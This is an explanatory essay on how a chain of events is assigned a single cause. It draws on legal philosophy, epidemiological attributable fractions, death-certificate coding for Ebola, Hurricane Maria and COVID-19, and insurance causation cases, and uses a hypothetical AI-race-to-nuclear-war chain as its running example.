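# Proximate and Underlying Causes of Catastrophe: How a Chain of Events Gets a Single Cause, and What the Choice Does to Risk Rankings and Budgets

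## What it means to name one cause

A catastrophe usually comes at the end of a chain of events. The proximate cause, or trigger, is the link in the chain nearest to the harm. An underlying cause is an earlier link that set the chain going or made the later links much more likely. People who compile lists of global dangers, forecast disasters, settle insurance claims or draft laws often have to put a whole chain under one heading. For that they need an attribution rule, a stated rule for deciding which cause or causes an event belongs under. The choice of rule can move a danger from the top of a list to the bottom. (Lawyers use "proximate cause" in a sense of their own: a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone liable.)

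A chain of events might have three links. Two nuclear powers race to build military AI, and war becomes more likely because each fears that the other will soon be able to disarm it. They then go to war. The explosions kill millions of people at once, but most of the victims die of hunger in the following years, because soot from the burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail across the world.

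A relief worker would say famine caused those later deaths, because food would have saved the victims. A historian comparing this war with earlier ones would say nuclear weapons, because no earlier war had made harvests fail worldwide. A diplomat would say the AI race, because the same arsenals had existed through decades of peace and the race was new. All three agree about what happened, but the relief worker is explaining how the victims died, the historian why the war reached so far, and the diplomat why it broke out when it did. Even the trigger, the cause nearest to the harm, could be either the famine or the launch of nuclear weapons, depending on whether the harm is taken to be the deaths or the war.

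### The but-for test

The usual way to check whether something belongs in the chain is to imagine events without it. X is a cause of Y if, without X, Y would not have happened or would have been very unlikely. Lawyers use a slightly stricter version, the but-for test, under which X is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Michael Moore, in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and tort (the law of civil wrongs). Including "very unlikely" helps with wars and epidemics, where nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise.

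All three links in the example pass the but-for test. Without the famine most of the victims would have lived, without nuclear weapons there would have been no soot, and without the race the war would probably not have happened. But so do the discovery of uranium and the meeting of the two presidents' grandparents. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, by Tony Honoré, describes a doctor who negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child conceived as a result grows up and murders someone. The victim would be alive but for the doctor's mistake, yet nobody would hold the doctor responsible for the murder.

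So the test lets in too much. In two kinds of case it also lets in too little.

One problem for the but-for test is overdetermination, where two or more causes were each enough for the harm. In Honoré's example, two huntsmen independently shoot a third person at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so by the but-for test neither huntsman caused the death. The same problem could arise if a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war happened in the same month, each putting enough dust or soot into the air to ruin the harvest.

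The but-for test also fails in cases of pre-emption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose someone gives a man a lethal dose of poison, and before it takes effect someone else fatally wounds him. He would have died without the wound, so the test doesn't count the wound as a cause, though it plainly killed him. The test does count it if we ask whether he would have died at that particular hour without it, but then anything that changes the hour of a death becomes a cause of that death. The same problem would arise in a catastrophe if missiles struck a country where a deadly engineered virus had already infected nearly everyone.

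One repair philosophers have proposed is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which requires a cause to be a needed part of some set of conditions that together were enough for the harm. Each huntsman's shot passes, because each belongs to a set that would have been enough without the other shot. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe another strategy, common to many recent theories, which is to imagine the rival cause absent and ask whether the harm then depends on the remaining one. This also gives the right answer for the huntsmen, but if used carelessly it gives the wrong one for the poisoned man. Without the wound, his death would depend on the poison, even though the poison never took effect. To avoid this mistake, one has to trace each process and find out which one led to his death. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 account is the best-known counterfactual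 theory, had enough doubts about how his theory handled pre-emption to make what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls "a fairly radical revision".

According to Moore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, courts always hold both parties liable when each of two culpable acts was enough to cause the harm, and in pre-emption cases they hold liable only the party whose act took effect first. But where several people each had a duty to prevent a harm, and any one person's failure was enough to let it happen, most courts hold none of them liable. Honoré, however, thought it intuitively clear that two contractors who both fail to deliver essential supplies should each be held responsible for the delay. This disagreement matters for catastrophes because failures of oversight are often omissions of this kind.

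### From many conditions to "the" cause

Many conditions pass the but-for test, so anyone who wants to list a catastrophe under a single heading has to pick one. Philosophers call this causal selection, and they have argued for well over a century about whether it has any basis in the facts.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), saw no scientific ground for singling out one condition of an event as its cause, and wrote of "the capricious manner in which we select from among the conditions". In his view the real cause is the whole set of conditions that together bring the event about, including negative ones such as the absence of anything to prevent it. When a man slips on a ladder and falls to his death, people say that the slip killed him and leave out his weight, without which he would not have fallen. They may say that a stone thrown into water sinks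 because the earth attracts it, because it is within range of that attraction, or because it is denser than water, and others will accept any of these. People even name absences as causes, as when they say that the enemy surprised an army because the sentinel was off his post, although his absence neither created the enemy nor put the soldiers to sleep.

Mill also explained why people tend to pick the last link in the chain as the cause. Most conditions are states that have lasted a long time, like a man's weight or a nuclear arsenal. The condition that completes the set is usually an event, and the effect follows it at once, so the event seems more closely tied to the effect than the other conditions. Mill called this an illusion, since every condition was equally indispensable. Sorting catastrophes by trigger feels natural for the same reason, so anyone who does it needs a better justification.

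Most philosophers have sided with Mill, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*. Lewis, for example, called the ways people single out a cause "principles of invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about them.

H. L. A. Hart and Honoré replied in a book, also called *Causation in the Law* (1959), that people's choices of cause are too predictable to be capricious. After a house fire, people name a short circuit, a dropped cigarette or an arsonist, and hardly ever the oxygen in the air. As Lipton (1992) summarizes their account in *Causation Outside the Law*, a condition that passes the but-for test counts as a cause only if it is a voluntary human act or something abnormal, meaning outside the usual state or working of the thing in question. Oxygen is normal in a house, so it is a mere condition there, but it could well be the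 cause of a fire in a laboratory built to be free of oxygen. What counts as abnormal also depends on who is asking. Hart and Honoré imagine a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, taking the government's food policy as a fixed part of life. A world food authority blames the government for failing to build up reserves, since droughts happen in many countries and most of them keep stocks.

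Finally, a later event must not have broken the link. If one person drops a lit cigarette in the bracken and another, acting independently, pours petrol on the dying flames, the second person caused the forest fire. But a later act doesn't always break the link. A driver who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York is still a cause of its loss when a thief takes it, because thieves commonly exploit such opportunities.

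In the war, the arsenals had been there for decades and so look like background, while the race was new. By the standards courts use, the order to launch, though voluntary, probably would not stop the race from counting as a cause. Under the test in Moore's entry, a later human act breaks the causal chain only if, among other conditions, the person acts independently of any motive the earlier party supplied. A president who launches because the race has convinced him that he is about to lose his deterrent does not meet that condition.

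Lipton agreed with Hart and Honoré that there is a pattern but disagreed about what it is. Many ordinary causes are neither voluntary nor abnormal. Pneumonia commonly kills old people, for example, and it is still the cause of death when it does. The drought and the missing reserves would each help to explain the famine even if both were normal everywhere. In his most useful case for thinking about risk, which Hart and Honoré also discuss, a driver speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a junction. If he had not been speeding earlier, he would have reached the junction at a different time and missed the lorry. The speeding was voluntary and abnormal and passes the but-for test, but nobody would call it a cause of the crash. Lipton argues that this is because it did not make a crash more likely. Forecasters need that requirement, because without it almost any earlier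 event would count as a cause of a war.

Another complaint, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on metaphysics, is that "abnormal" is so vague that Hart and Honoré's view differs from Mill's only in words. The same entry describes a way to reconcile the two views, based on the idea that a question about causes usually implies a comparison. Someone who asks what caused an explosion wants to know how this occasion differed from similar ones on which nothing exploded. People with different comparisons in mind will pick different causes, which looks arbitrary to an outsider, but most people agree once the comparison is fixed. The best reading of the war example also seems to be that the relief worker, the historian and the diplomat were each comparing the event with something different. A heading such as "deaths from AI" is likewise incomplete until someone states the comparison,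 which compilers of risk lists seldom do.

### How much of a risk belongs to each factor

Epidemiologists have long had a way to avoid picking a winner. For each factor they calculate how much of the risk would go away if that factor alone were gone. The attributable share of a factor is

(risk with the factor − risk without it) ÷ risk with the factor

with everything else staying the same. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, gives the version used in public health, which starts from the average risk in a whole population, some of whom smoke, say, and some of whom do not. Where everyone is exposed, the two formulas are identical. Everyone on earth lives with the same nuclear arsenals, so the simple one will do here.

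Suppose the risk of nuclear war over some period is 4% with both the arsenals and an AI race, 1% with the arsenals alone, and 0% without the arsenals, whether or not there is a race. Ending the race would cut the risk from 4% to 1%, so the race's share of the risk is (4 − 1) ÷ 4, or 75%. Abolishing the arsenals would cut the risk to 0%, so their share is 100%. The two shares add up to 175%.

Of the 4 percentage points of risk, 1 depends only on the arsenals and 3 depend on both the arsenals and the race. Ending the race would remove 3 points, or 75% of the risk, and abolishing the arsenals would remove all 4, or 100%. These shares add up to 175% because the same 3 points are in both. Each share correctly measures how much of the risk would be removed by eliminating that one cause. Adding the shares as if they were separate parts of the risk is double counting, which means including the same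 possible event in the totals of two or more causes.

A compiler who wants figures that do add up has to give the 3 shared points to one side or the other.

| Rule | Nuclear weapons | AI race | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| File every war under its trigger | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| File under the race every war that would not have happened without it | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| List what removing each factor alone would save | 4% | 3% | 7% |

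The top row is the ordinary risk table, in which AI looks harmless. In the middle row, AI is three times as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Both rows come from the same three numbers and add up to the true total. They differ only in which factor is imagined to be removed first. Removing the arsenals first credits them with all 4 points and leaves none for the race, while removing the race first credits it with 3. (The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, averages over the possible orders.) The middle row is also harder to use in practice, because after a real war nobody could be certain whether it would have happened without the race.

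The same happens with real health data. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* uses the Global Burden of Disease study's 2017 figures for deaths from cancer of the oesophagus. The share attributed to smoking was 39.1%, to alcohol 31.8%, to a diet low in fruit 19.0%, to high body mass index 18.6% and to chewing tobacco 7.3%. These five shares add up to 115.8%. Many of the people who died both smoked and drank, and for some of them giving up either would have prevented the death. Causal chains add to the overlap. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* notes that some risk factors act through others closer to the disease. A poor diet, for instance, does some of its harm by raising cholesterol and blood pressure. Similarly, the AI race in the example does harm only through the arsenals.

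The sum can also be less than 100% when either cause would be enough on its own. Suppose two unrelated dangers each have a 10% chance of ending civilization this century. The combined risk is 19%, not 20%, because in 1% of cases both would have struck. Removing either danger leaves a risk of 10%, so each has a share of 9 ÷ 19, about 47%, and the two shares add up to about 95%. The missing 5% represents the cases where both would have struck, since removing only one danger wouldn't have prevented the catastrophe.

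Levine warns against reading much into a large share, because anyone can enlarge a share by defining the factor more broadly. Being over 15 has a share of close to 100% in breast cancer, but nobody learns anything about the disease from that figure. Similarly, a compiler who widened "AI race" to "advanced technology" would push its share of the war risk up to 100%, since nuclear weapons are advanced technology too. Levine also asks what intervention would bring about the reduction while changing nothing else. People could in principle lose weight by eating less or by liposuction, with quite different effects on how many of them die, but the share attributed to obesity is the same either way. A 100% share for the arsenals has the same weakness. It would be the same whether two governments gave up their weapons under a treaty with inspections or one destroyed the other's in a surprise attack.

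Timing also affects the share attributed to a cause. *Causal models in epidemiology* reports a result of Greenland and Robins (1988) that the usual calculation generally understates the proportion of cases in which a factor played a causal role, because it misses cases that the factor only brought forward. If the arsenals alone would have led to a war in 2090 and the race brings it on in 2040, the race's share over the whole century is zero, because there is one war either way. That figure leaves out the 50 years by which the race brought the war forward, which would matter to people living in 2040. The shorter the period a forecaster chooses, the more of the race's effect will show up in the figures.

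### Counting, blaming and preventing

Honoré's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes between using the idea of a cause to predict what will follow from given conditions, to explain what has already happened, and to determine how far someone is responsible for an outcome. Much writing about catastrophic risk consists of sorting events into a table, a use he does not list. For risk lists, laws and budgets, the purposes that matter most are counting, blaming and preventing, and there is no reason to expect one rule for attributing causes to suit all three.

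Anyone counting events by cause must assign each event to exactly one class so that the classes add up to the total. Almost any rule works if everyone applies it the same way, and classifying by trigger is a reasonable practical choice because the trigger is usually easier to observe than what lay behind it. But the resulting count for each cause does not measure how much safer the world would be without that cause.

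Blame falls on people and institutions, not on events such as famines. Hart and Honoré's attention to voluntary acts and broken causal chains matters most here. Mill's remark about a chairman's casting vote also applies. The vote counted for no more than any other on the winning side, but people single it out to stress his responsibility. Shares of blame do not have to add up to 100%, since courts routinely hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole of a harm they caused together. Blame also does not always follow causation, since employers answer for harm their employees do and insurers pay for fires they did not start. Some legal theorists, such as Richard Posner, would put responsibility on whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply, which makes blame a tool of prevention.

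For prevention, any link that someone can cut is worth knowing about, whether or not it would be named "the" cause. MichaelA, JustinShovelain and David_Kristoffersson (2020), in *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe*, draw such chains step by step, from risky research through a first harmful event and the collapse of civilization to human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. They match prevention to the stretch before the first harm, mitigation to the stretch between that harm and collapse, and measures that improve the odds of recovery to the stretch after collapse. In the war example, an agreement to slow the AI race would act early, cuts to the arsenals would act in the middle, and grain reserves would act only once the soot was in the air. They also point out that dangers with very different origins can look much alike once the harm has begun.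 Grain reserves would help after a nuclear war, a large eruption or an asteroid strike. A table sorted by trigger splits their value across three rows, so a reader who considers each row separately will probably underrate them.

"Nuclear 4%, AI 0%" is accurate as a count of triggers but misleading as a guide to spending. A funder who divided a prevention budget in those proportions would spend nothing on ending the race, which accounts for three quarters of the risk in the example. The race is what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "risk factor", something that raises the probability of a catastrophe whether or not it could cause one by itself, but the funder still has to decide how much to spend on it. The attributable shares are a better guide than the trigger table, though they leave out what each measure would cost and how likely it is to work. If slowing the race is far easier than abolishing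 the arsenals, the money is better spent on the race, even though its share is smaller.

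## Death records in epidemics and after a hurricane

Death certificates provide the most widely used rule for assigning an event to a single cause. A certificate now lists three causes on average (Harteloh, *COVID-19 as cause of death*, 2025), but national statistics count each death only once. In 1948 an international conference agreed to count it under its "underlying cause". *Cause of death*, a World Health Organization (WHO) web page, defines this as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death". If the fatal injury came from an accident or violence, the underlying cause is the circumstances that produced it. The purpose of the 1948 rule was prevention. According to *Medical Certification of Cause of Death*, a WHO booklet for physicians, the most effective public health measure is to stop the first cause from operating.

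### Filling in a certificate

The University of Melbourne's *Medical certification of cause of death* (2017), a guide for doctors, describes a 60-year-old woman with high blood pressure who came to hospital after a week of abdominal pain and vomiting. Part of her bowel had become trapped in a hernia and perforated. Surgeons released the hernia and removed the damaged bowel, but two days later she developed peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, and died.

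The doctor writes the condition that led directly to death on line (a) of Part 1, the cause of that condition on the next line, and so on back to the start of the causal chain. Part 2 is for conditions that contributed to the death but were not in that chain.

| Line | Entry | Time from onset to death |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Peritonitis | 2 days |
| 1(b) | Bowel perforation | 1 week |
| 1(c) | Strangulated femoral hernia | 1 week |
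| 2 | Hypertension | Unknown |

The underlying cause is the entry on the lowest used line of Part 1, so this death is counted as a hernia death, though sorting by trigger would have made it a peritonitis death. In the guide's other case, a truck hits a 23-year-old man, who dies of shock five hours later. His death is counted as that of a pedestrian hit by a truck, and neither the shock nor the fractures that led to it appear in the single-cause table.

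Doctors don't always write such tidy chains, so WHO's *ICD-11 MMS*, the current edition of the international classification of diseases, has detailed instructions for the coders who process certificates. Coders first check whether the first condition on the lowest line could have caused everything above it. If it could not, they start from line (a) and work down, reading each line from left to right and taking the first condition that could have caused the previous one. The order in which a doctor lists conditions on a line can therefore change the recorded cause of death. In one pair of examples, line (a) is pneumonia and line (c) is "coronary atherosclerosis and tripped on carpet". If the doctor writes "hip fracture and heart failure" on line (b), the coder traces the pneumonia to the fracture and the fracture to the trip, and the death is recorded as an accident. If the doctor writes "heart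 failure and hip fracture", the same death is attributed to diseased arteries.

The rules also make exceptions in which a later link replaces the first. When hardening of the arteries throughout the body leads to hardening of the heart's arteries and then to a heart attack, coders count the heart attack as the underlying cause. WHO concedes that some of its instructions may look wrong to a doctor, but it tells countries to follow them anyway because it aims to produce the most useful statistics, and countries can compare their figures only if they all use the same rules.

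### The Ebola epidemic's other deaths

When someone dies of a disease, the causal chain on the death certificate includes only conditions in the patient's body. A child who dies of malaria because the local clinic has closed counts as a malaria death, regardless of why the clinic closed. WHO's "underlying cause" is therefore narrower than the general meaning of the term, which would include the closure.

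Many clinics closed in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone during the Ebola epidemic of 2014–15. Health workers died, and patients stayed away for fear of catching Ebola. In *Effects of Response to 2014–2015 Ebola Outbreak on Deaths from Malaria, HIV/AIDS*, Parpia, Ndeffo-Mbah and colleagues (2016) estimated how many more people died of malaria, HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis as a result. They built a computer model of each disease and kept only the settings that reproduced existing estimates of deaths before the epidemic. Then they ran the models with and without a loss of treatment from June 2014 to March 2015. In their main scenario, half of all treatment stopped. They counted only the groups at highest risk: children under five for malaria, people aged 15 to 49 for HIV/AIDS, and everyone with active tuberculosis.

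| Country | Reported deaths from Ebola | Estimated extra deaths from the three diseases (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 2,170 | 6,269 (2,564–12,407) |
| Liberia | 4,162 | 1,535 (522–2,878) |
| Sierra Leone | 3,629 | 2,819 (844–4,844) |
| Total | 9,961 | 10,623 |

About 6,800 of the extra deaths were young children with malaria, although Ebola itself mainly struck young adults.

These totals depend heavily on the assumption that half of treatment stopped. The central estimates for the three countries add up to about 3,000 extra deaths if 10% of treatment was lost and about 20,000 if 90% was lost. For the extra deaths to exceed those from Ebola, the loss had to be just over 15% in Guinea but more than 65% in Sierra Leone. *Effects of the West Africa Ebola Virus Disease on Health-Care Utilization*, a systematic review, reports measured declines. In Guinea, HIV testing fell by 46% and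 the number of new HIV patients starting treatment by 47%, both close to the assumption. At one hospital in Sierra Leone, admissions of children with malaria fell by 80%, but fever cases seen at health facilities in Guinea fell by only 15%. Malaria in Guinea accounts for 40% of all the extra deaths in the main scenario, so the total would be much lower if treatment for severe malaria there fell as little as visits for fever did.

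Walker, White and colleagues (2015) built a separate model of malaria alone in *Malaria morbidity and mortality in Ebola-affected countries caused by decreased health-care capacity*. They estimated that losing half of care would cause about 5,200 extra deaths across the three countries, not far from Parpia and colleagues' estimate of 6,800. The similar results offer some reassurance about how the two teams modelled malaria, but they can't confirm that half of care was lost, because both teams assumed it.

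The best guess is that the Ebola epidemic killed about as many people by disrupting care as the virus killed directly, though anywhere from a third as many to twice as many is plausible. Statistics based on death certificates would list all the deaths from disrupted care under malaria, HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis. A health ministry that looked only at deaths listed under Ebola would miss about half of the epidemic's toll, and would probably spend too little on keeping ordinary clinics open during the next epidemic.

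### Three counts for one hurricane

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and the government's first official count was 64 deaths. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a procedure for recording how a disaster contributed to a death, directly or indirectly, but Puerto Rico had not put it into practice before the storm, according to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*. Without it, doctors could easily certify that a patient had died of illness alone when lack of medicine or a cancelled operation had caused the death.

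For *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Kishore and Marqués's team surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households instead of using death certificates. They used the deaths in those households to calculate the death rate between the hurricane and the end of 2017. The rate was 62% higher than in the same period of 2016, which implied 4,645 extra deaths across the island. They attributed a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted health care. The average household went 84 days without electricity.

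The 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 4,645 ran from 793 to 8,498. The interval was wide because a sample of that size contains few deaths, and each one represents many across the island. In its published answers to common questions about the survey, the Harvard FXB Center (2018) began the answer on the death toll with "We do not know exactly how many people died." The estimate was also probably too low, since nobody could interview a household in which everyone had died.

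The government commissioned its own study from George Washington University. Researchers there compared deaths recorded on the island from September 2017 to February 2018 with the number expected from earlier years, allowing for the many people who had left. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths, with a 95% interval of 2,658 to 3,290, and the government adopted that estimate.

Other estimates from death records vary. *Many old people taking care of old people* cites an estimate of 1,205 deaths, while a review described in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* settled on 3,000 to 3,500 for the period up to early spring 2018. Part of the difference comes from how researchers treat migration. If they assume that more people left, they expect fewer deaths among those who stayed, so more of the recorded deaths count as excess.

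Of the three well-known figures, 2,975 is the best estimate because it comes from records for the whole island. The figure is consistent with the survey, since it lies well inside the survey's interval. The survey was mainly useful as an independent check when the government had refused the researchers access to its latest figures. Even the bottom of the survey's interval was 12 times the official count.

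The dispute affected record-keeping. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* reports that the island's Department of Health began requiring all licensed physicians to train in certifying deaths to which a hurricane contributed.

### Dying with COVID-19 or from it

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people argued about whether officials were making the opposite error and counting too many deaths. Most people who died were old and already ill. Under the ordinary rule, a doctor could regard the infection as a late stage in the decline of someone with diabetes or dementia, as doctors often do with pneumonia.

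In its *International Guidelines for Certification and Classification (Coding) of COVID-19* (2020), WHO told coders not to treat COVID-19 as the result of any other condition, and told doctors to list long-term illnesses in Part 2 of the death certificate. A death counted as due to COVID-19 if it resulted from an illness consistent with the disease in a confirmed or probable case, unless there was a clear alternative cause. In one of the guidelines' examples, an infected person dies after a car crash. The crash is the underlying cause, and the doctor may mention COVID-19 in Part 2 if it made the consequences of the crash worse.

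Harteloh measured how much WHO's special rule mattered by coding the same death certificates in more than one way. He used all 51,288 Dutch certificates from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned COVID-19, excluding accidents, suicides and violence. Under the special rule, COVID-19 was the underlying cause in 94% of them. It was at the start of the chain, where the ordinary rule looks for the cause, in 76%. He then applied a further rule that coders use for pneumonia, which allows a serious illness listed in Part 2, such as dementia, diabetes or cancer, to become the underlying cause. With that rule added, COVID-19 was the underlying cause in 49%. The difference between 94% and 49% is almost 23,000 deaths.

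Harteloh thinks the special rule was a mistake because it counted people who died with the disease alongside people who died from it, and made COVID-19 hard to compare with causes coded in the usual way. The second objection is strong. But the 49% understates the share of these people for whom COVID-19 was a but-for cause of death. Harteloh himself says that when COVID-19 acted together with another illness, the patient would not have died at that moment without the virus. One of the higher figures is therefore a better estimate of how many deaths the virus caused or hastened, with some allowance for certificates that recorded only a positive test.

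Deaths that had nothing to do with the infection were a bigger problem in Denmark. Its daily count included everyone who died within 30 days of a positive test. This worked tolerably while infections were rare. By mid-February 2022, with the Omicron variant spreading, 22% of the population had tested positive in the previous 30 days, so many people who died of something else were in the count too. Friis, Martin-Bertelsen and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 mortality attenuated during widespread Omicron transmission, Denmark, 2020 to 2022*, corrected for this with a simple formula:

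deaths due to COVID-19 = (C − P × D) ÷ (1 − P)

Here D is the number of deaths from all causes, C is the number in the 30-day count, and P is the share of the population with a recent positive test. The formula assumes that people who die of unrelated causes are as likely as anyone else to have tested positive. Suppose 1,000 people die, 400 of them are in the count, and P is 22%. Then COVID-19 caused (400 − 220) ÷ 0.78, or about 231 deaths, and the other 169 deaths in the count were coincidental. Friis and colleagues applied the formula separately to each age group and found that the coincidental share rose from 10–20% earlier in the pandemic to around 40% under Omicron.

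Death certificates showed the same shift. Among deaths in the 30-day count with a validated certificate, the share with COVID-19 as the underlying cause fell from 60–75% before 2022 to 25–35% in the months that followed. Over the whole period to May 2022, it was 55%. The share is lower than the formula would suggest partly because the formula also includes deaths to which COVID-19 only contributed.

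Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected from past trends, so it does not depend on the cause listed on each death certificate. In effect, it applies the but-for test to a whole population. The steep rise in Denmark's 30-day count in early 2022 did not show up in its excess mortality. Worldwide, by contrast, the reported count was too low. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million, against 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths.

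The gap between excess deaths and reported COVID-19 deaths includes both unreported COVID-19 deaths and deaths from disrupted health care, and the total alone doesn't show how many of each there were. It also doesn't separate the deaths from two epidemics that strike together, as COVID-19 and influenza did in Denmark in March 2022. Excess mortality also depends on how researchers estimate the deaths that would have happened anyway, as the range of estimates for Hurricane Maria shows. It is usually the best single measure of a disaster's size, but a government deciding between vaccines and hospital capacity would still need to know what people died of.

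### Two ledgers for the same deaths

The Global Burden of Disease study, a long-running effort to measure ill health around the world, deals with the problem by keeping two separate tallies. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) presents the tally of causes from the latest edition, which runs to 2023. It assigns each death to exactly one of the 292 causes, so the shares add up to 100%. Much of this tally comes from statistical models because death records are so poor. WHO reports that countries supplied a cause for only about a third of the estimated 61 million deaths in 2023, and a meaningful code for only about a fifth.

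The companion paper, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, estimates the share of the world's ill health attributable to each of 88 risk factors that people could in principle change. It measures ill health in years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. Like the shares for oesophageal cancer, these totals overlap. A death from a heart attack is counted once when deaths are sorted by cause, but it can add to the totals for both smoking and high blood pressure.

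The risk factors are mostly habits, bodily conditions and surroundings, such as smoking, obesity and air pollution. They do not include an epidemic that closes clinics, so even with two ledgers the study would not show how many malaria deaths Ebola caused. The arrangement would work for a list of catastrophes if the compiler chose broader risk factors. A nuclear war that grew out of an AI race would go into the cause ledger once, as a nuclear war, and the race would get its 75% share in the risk-factor ledger.

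## Insurance claims after a torpedo and after COVID-19

An insurance policy covers some perils and excludes others, so when a loss has several causes, whether the insurer pays can depend on which cause counts. If the insurer refuses, the customer can go to court, and judges have been working out rules for such cases for centuries.

English law makes an insurer liable for losses "proximately caused" by a peril in the policy, unless the policy provides otherwise. The phrase goes back to Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1596 that the law looks to the near cause, because considering "the causes of causes" would be endless. Bacon therefore meant the trigger. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), this meaning gradually gave way during the 19th century to one based on Aristotle's "efficient" cause, which is whatever brings a change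 about. A current treatise, i-law's *Law of Insurance Contracts*, defines the proximate cause as "the dominant or effective or operative cause", which may come well before the trigger.

### The torpedoed ship

The leading case, *Leyland Shipping Co Ltd v Norwich Union Fire Insurance Society Ltd*, dates from the First World War. According to a digest of the case, a German submarine torpedoed a ship 25 miles from Le Havre. She began to settle at the bow, but tugs helped her to a quay in the outer harbour. A gale then bumped her against it, and the harbour authorities, fearing that she would block the quay, ordered her to a berth just inside the breakwater. There she touched bottom at each ebb tide and floated again with the flood. After two days her bulkheads gave way and she sank.

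The policy covered perils of the sea but excluded all consequences of hostilities. The owners claimed for a loss by perils of the sea, since the ship had sunk in a harbour after repeated groundings. The insurers attributed the loss to the torpedo.

In 1918 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, sided with the insurers. Lord Shaw said the proximate cause was the one "proximate in efficiency", and that treating it as the one nearest in time was "out of the question". Lord Dunedin thought an ordinary man would have no difficulty saying that the ship was lost because a torpedo had hit her.

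Common sense gives little help beyond easy cases. In its 2021 judgment, the UK Supreme Court stated more exactly that a peril is the proximate cause if it made the loss inevitable in the ordinary course of events. A sufficiently abnormal event can break the connection, but human actions generally do not, unless they are wholly unreasonable or erratic. Tides are normal in a harbour, and moving a sinking ship away from a quay is reasonable, so the torpedo remained the proximate cause. The test has much in common with Hart and Honoré's account of how people pick causes.

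The judges also had fewer possible causes to consider than a historian would. Judges in insurance cases start with the perils that the policy covers or excludes, and ask whether any of them contributed to the loss. The decisions to build the ship and to send her to Le Havre both pass the but-for test, but neither is a peril in the policy, so nobody had to explain why neither counted as the cause.

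Sometimes two perils are about equally important. A yacht called the *Miss Jay Jay* sank through a combination of rough seas, which her policy covered, and bad design, which it neither covered nor excluded. The Court of Appeal made the insurers pay. Insurers usually don't have to pay if the policy expressly excludes one of the two causes. In the *Wayne Tank* case of 1974, a factory burned down because equipment was defective and an employee left it running overnight untested. The Supreme Court cites that case for the general rule that the exclusion prevails.

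### One infection among thousands

In March 2020 the British government ordered pubs, theatres, hairdressers and many other businesses to close. Thousands of them claimed on their business interruption insurance, and insurers refused to pay many of the claims. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers, brought a test case against eight of them on behalf of policyholders. The court examined 21 sample policy wordings. Brick Court Chambers' *Supreme Court clarifies the scope and effect of business interruption policies* (2021) says the ruling was meant to settle general questions for about 700 similar policies.

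Many of the policies had a "disease clause", which typically covered losses following a case of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises. The Supreme Court agreed with the insurers that each person's illness was a separate event and that the policy covered only the effects of illnesses inside that radius. The government had ordered businesses to close in response to infections all over the country, so claims depended on whether the few infections near one pub could be said to have caused it to close.

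The insurers said no, arguing from the but-for test that the government would have closed the country's pubs even if there had been no COVID-19 cases within 25 miles of the pub. The judges agreed that it probably would have. They also accepted that the test gives the right answer in the vast majority of legal cases, but they thought it failed in this one.

The FCA had produced a map showing that about 20 circles of that size would cover nearly all of England. Without the infections in any one circle, the lockdown would still have happened, so under the insurers' test no single circle's infections caused it. Every policyholder would lose, even though the government was responding to the infections in all the circles together.

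The judges compared this to 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, which makes this example harder than that of the two huntsmen, where either shot was enough. But it would be absurd to say that nobody caused the bus to fall. Each person passes the NESS test as a needed member of some group just large enough to move the bus. The court likewise treated every case of COVID-19 that had occurred by the date of a government order as an equally effective cause of that order, so a business had to show only that at least one of those cases was within its circle.

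Counsel for the insurer QBE made a more moderate proposal, to weigh all the cases inside the circle against all those outside. For COVID-19, the cases outside would always outnumber those inside. The judges replied that nothing in the policies indicated what proportion would be enough, and that the results would be whimsical. Suppose the rule requires a majority of cases inside the circle, and an outbreak has 60 inside and 50 outside. The insurer pays. If another 20 people outside the circle had fallen ill, with the same restrictions and the same loss to the business, the insurer would owe nothing. The judges did not think either party could have intended that.

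The decision creates an odd boundary of its own, because the same order could close two cafés and only the one with an infected neighbour could claim. The court answered that a fixed radius, like a speed limit, is arbitrary at the edges but easy to apply. That seems right for a contract, since the customer buys cover up to a stated line.

This rule would not work for a table of causes. Under it, the infections in each of the 20 circles count as a cause of the whole lockdown, so a compiler who assigned the full cost to each circle would count that cost 20 times. The insurers did not face that problem, because each policy covered only one business's losses.

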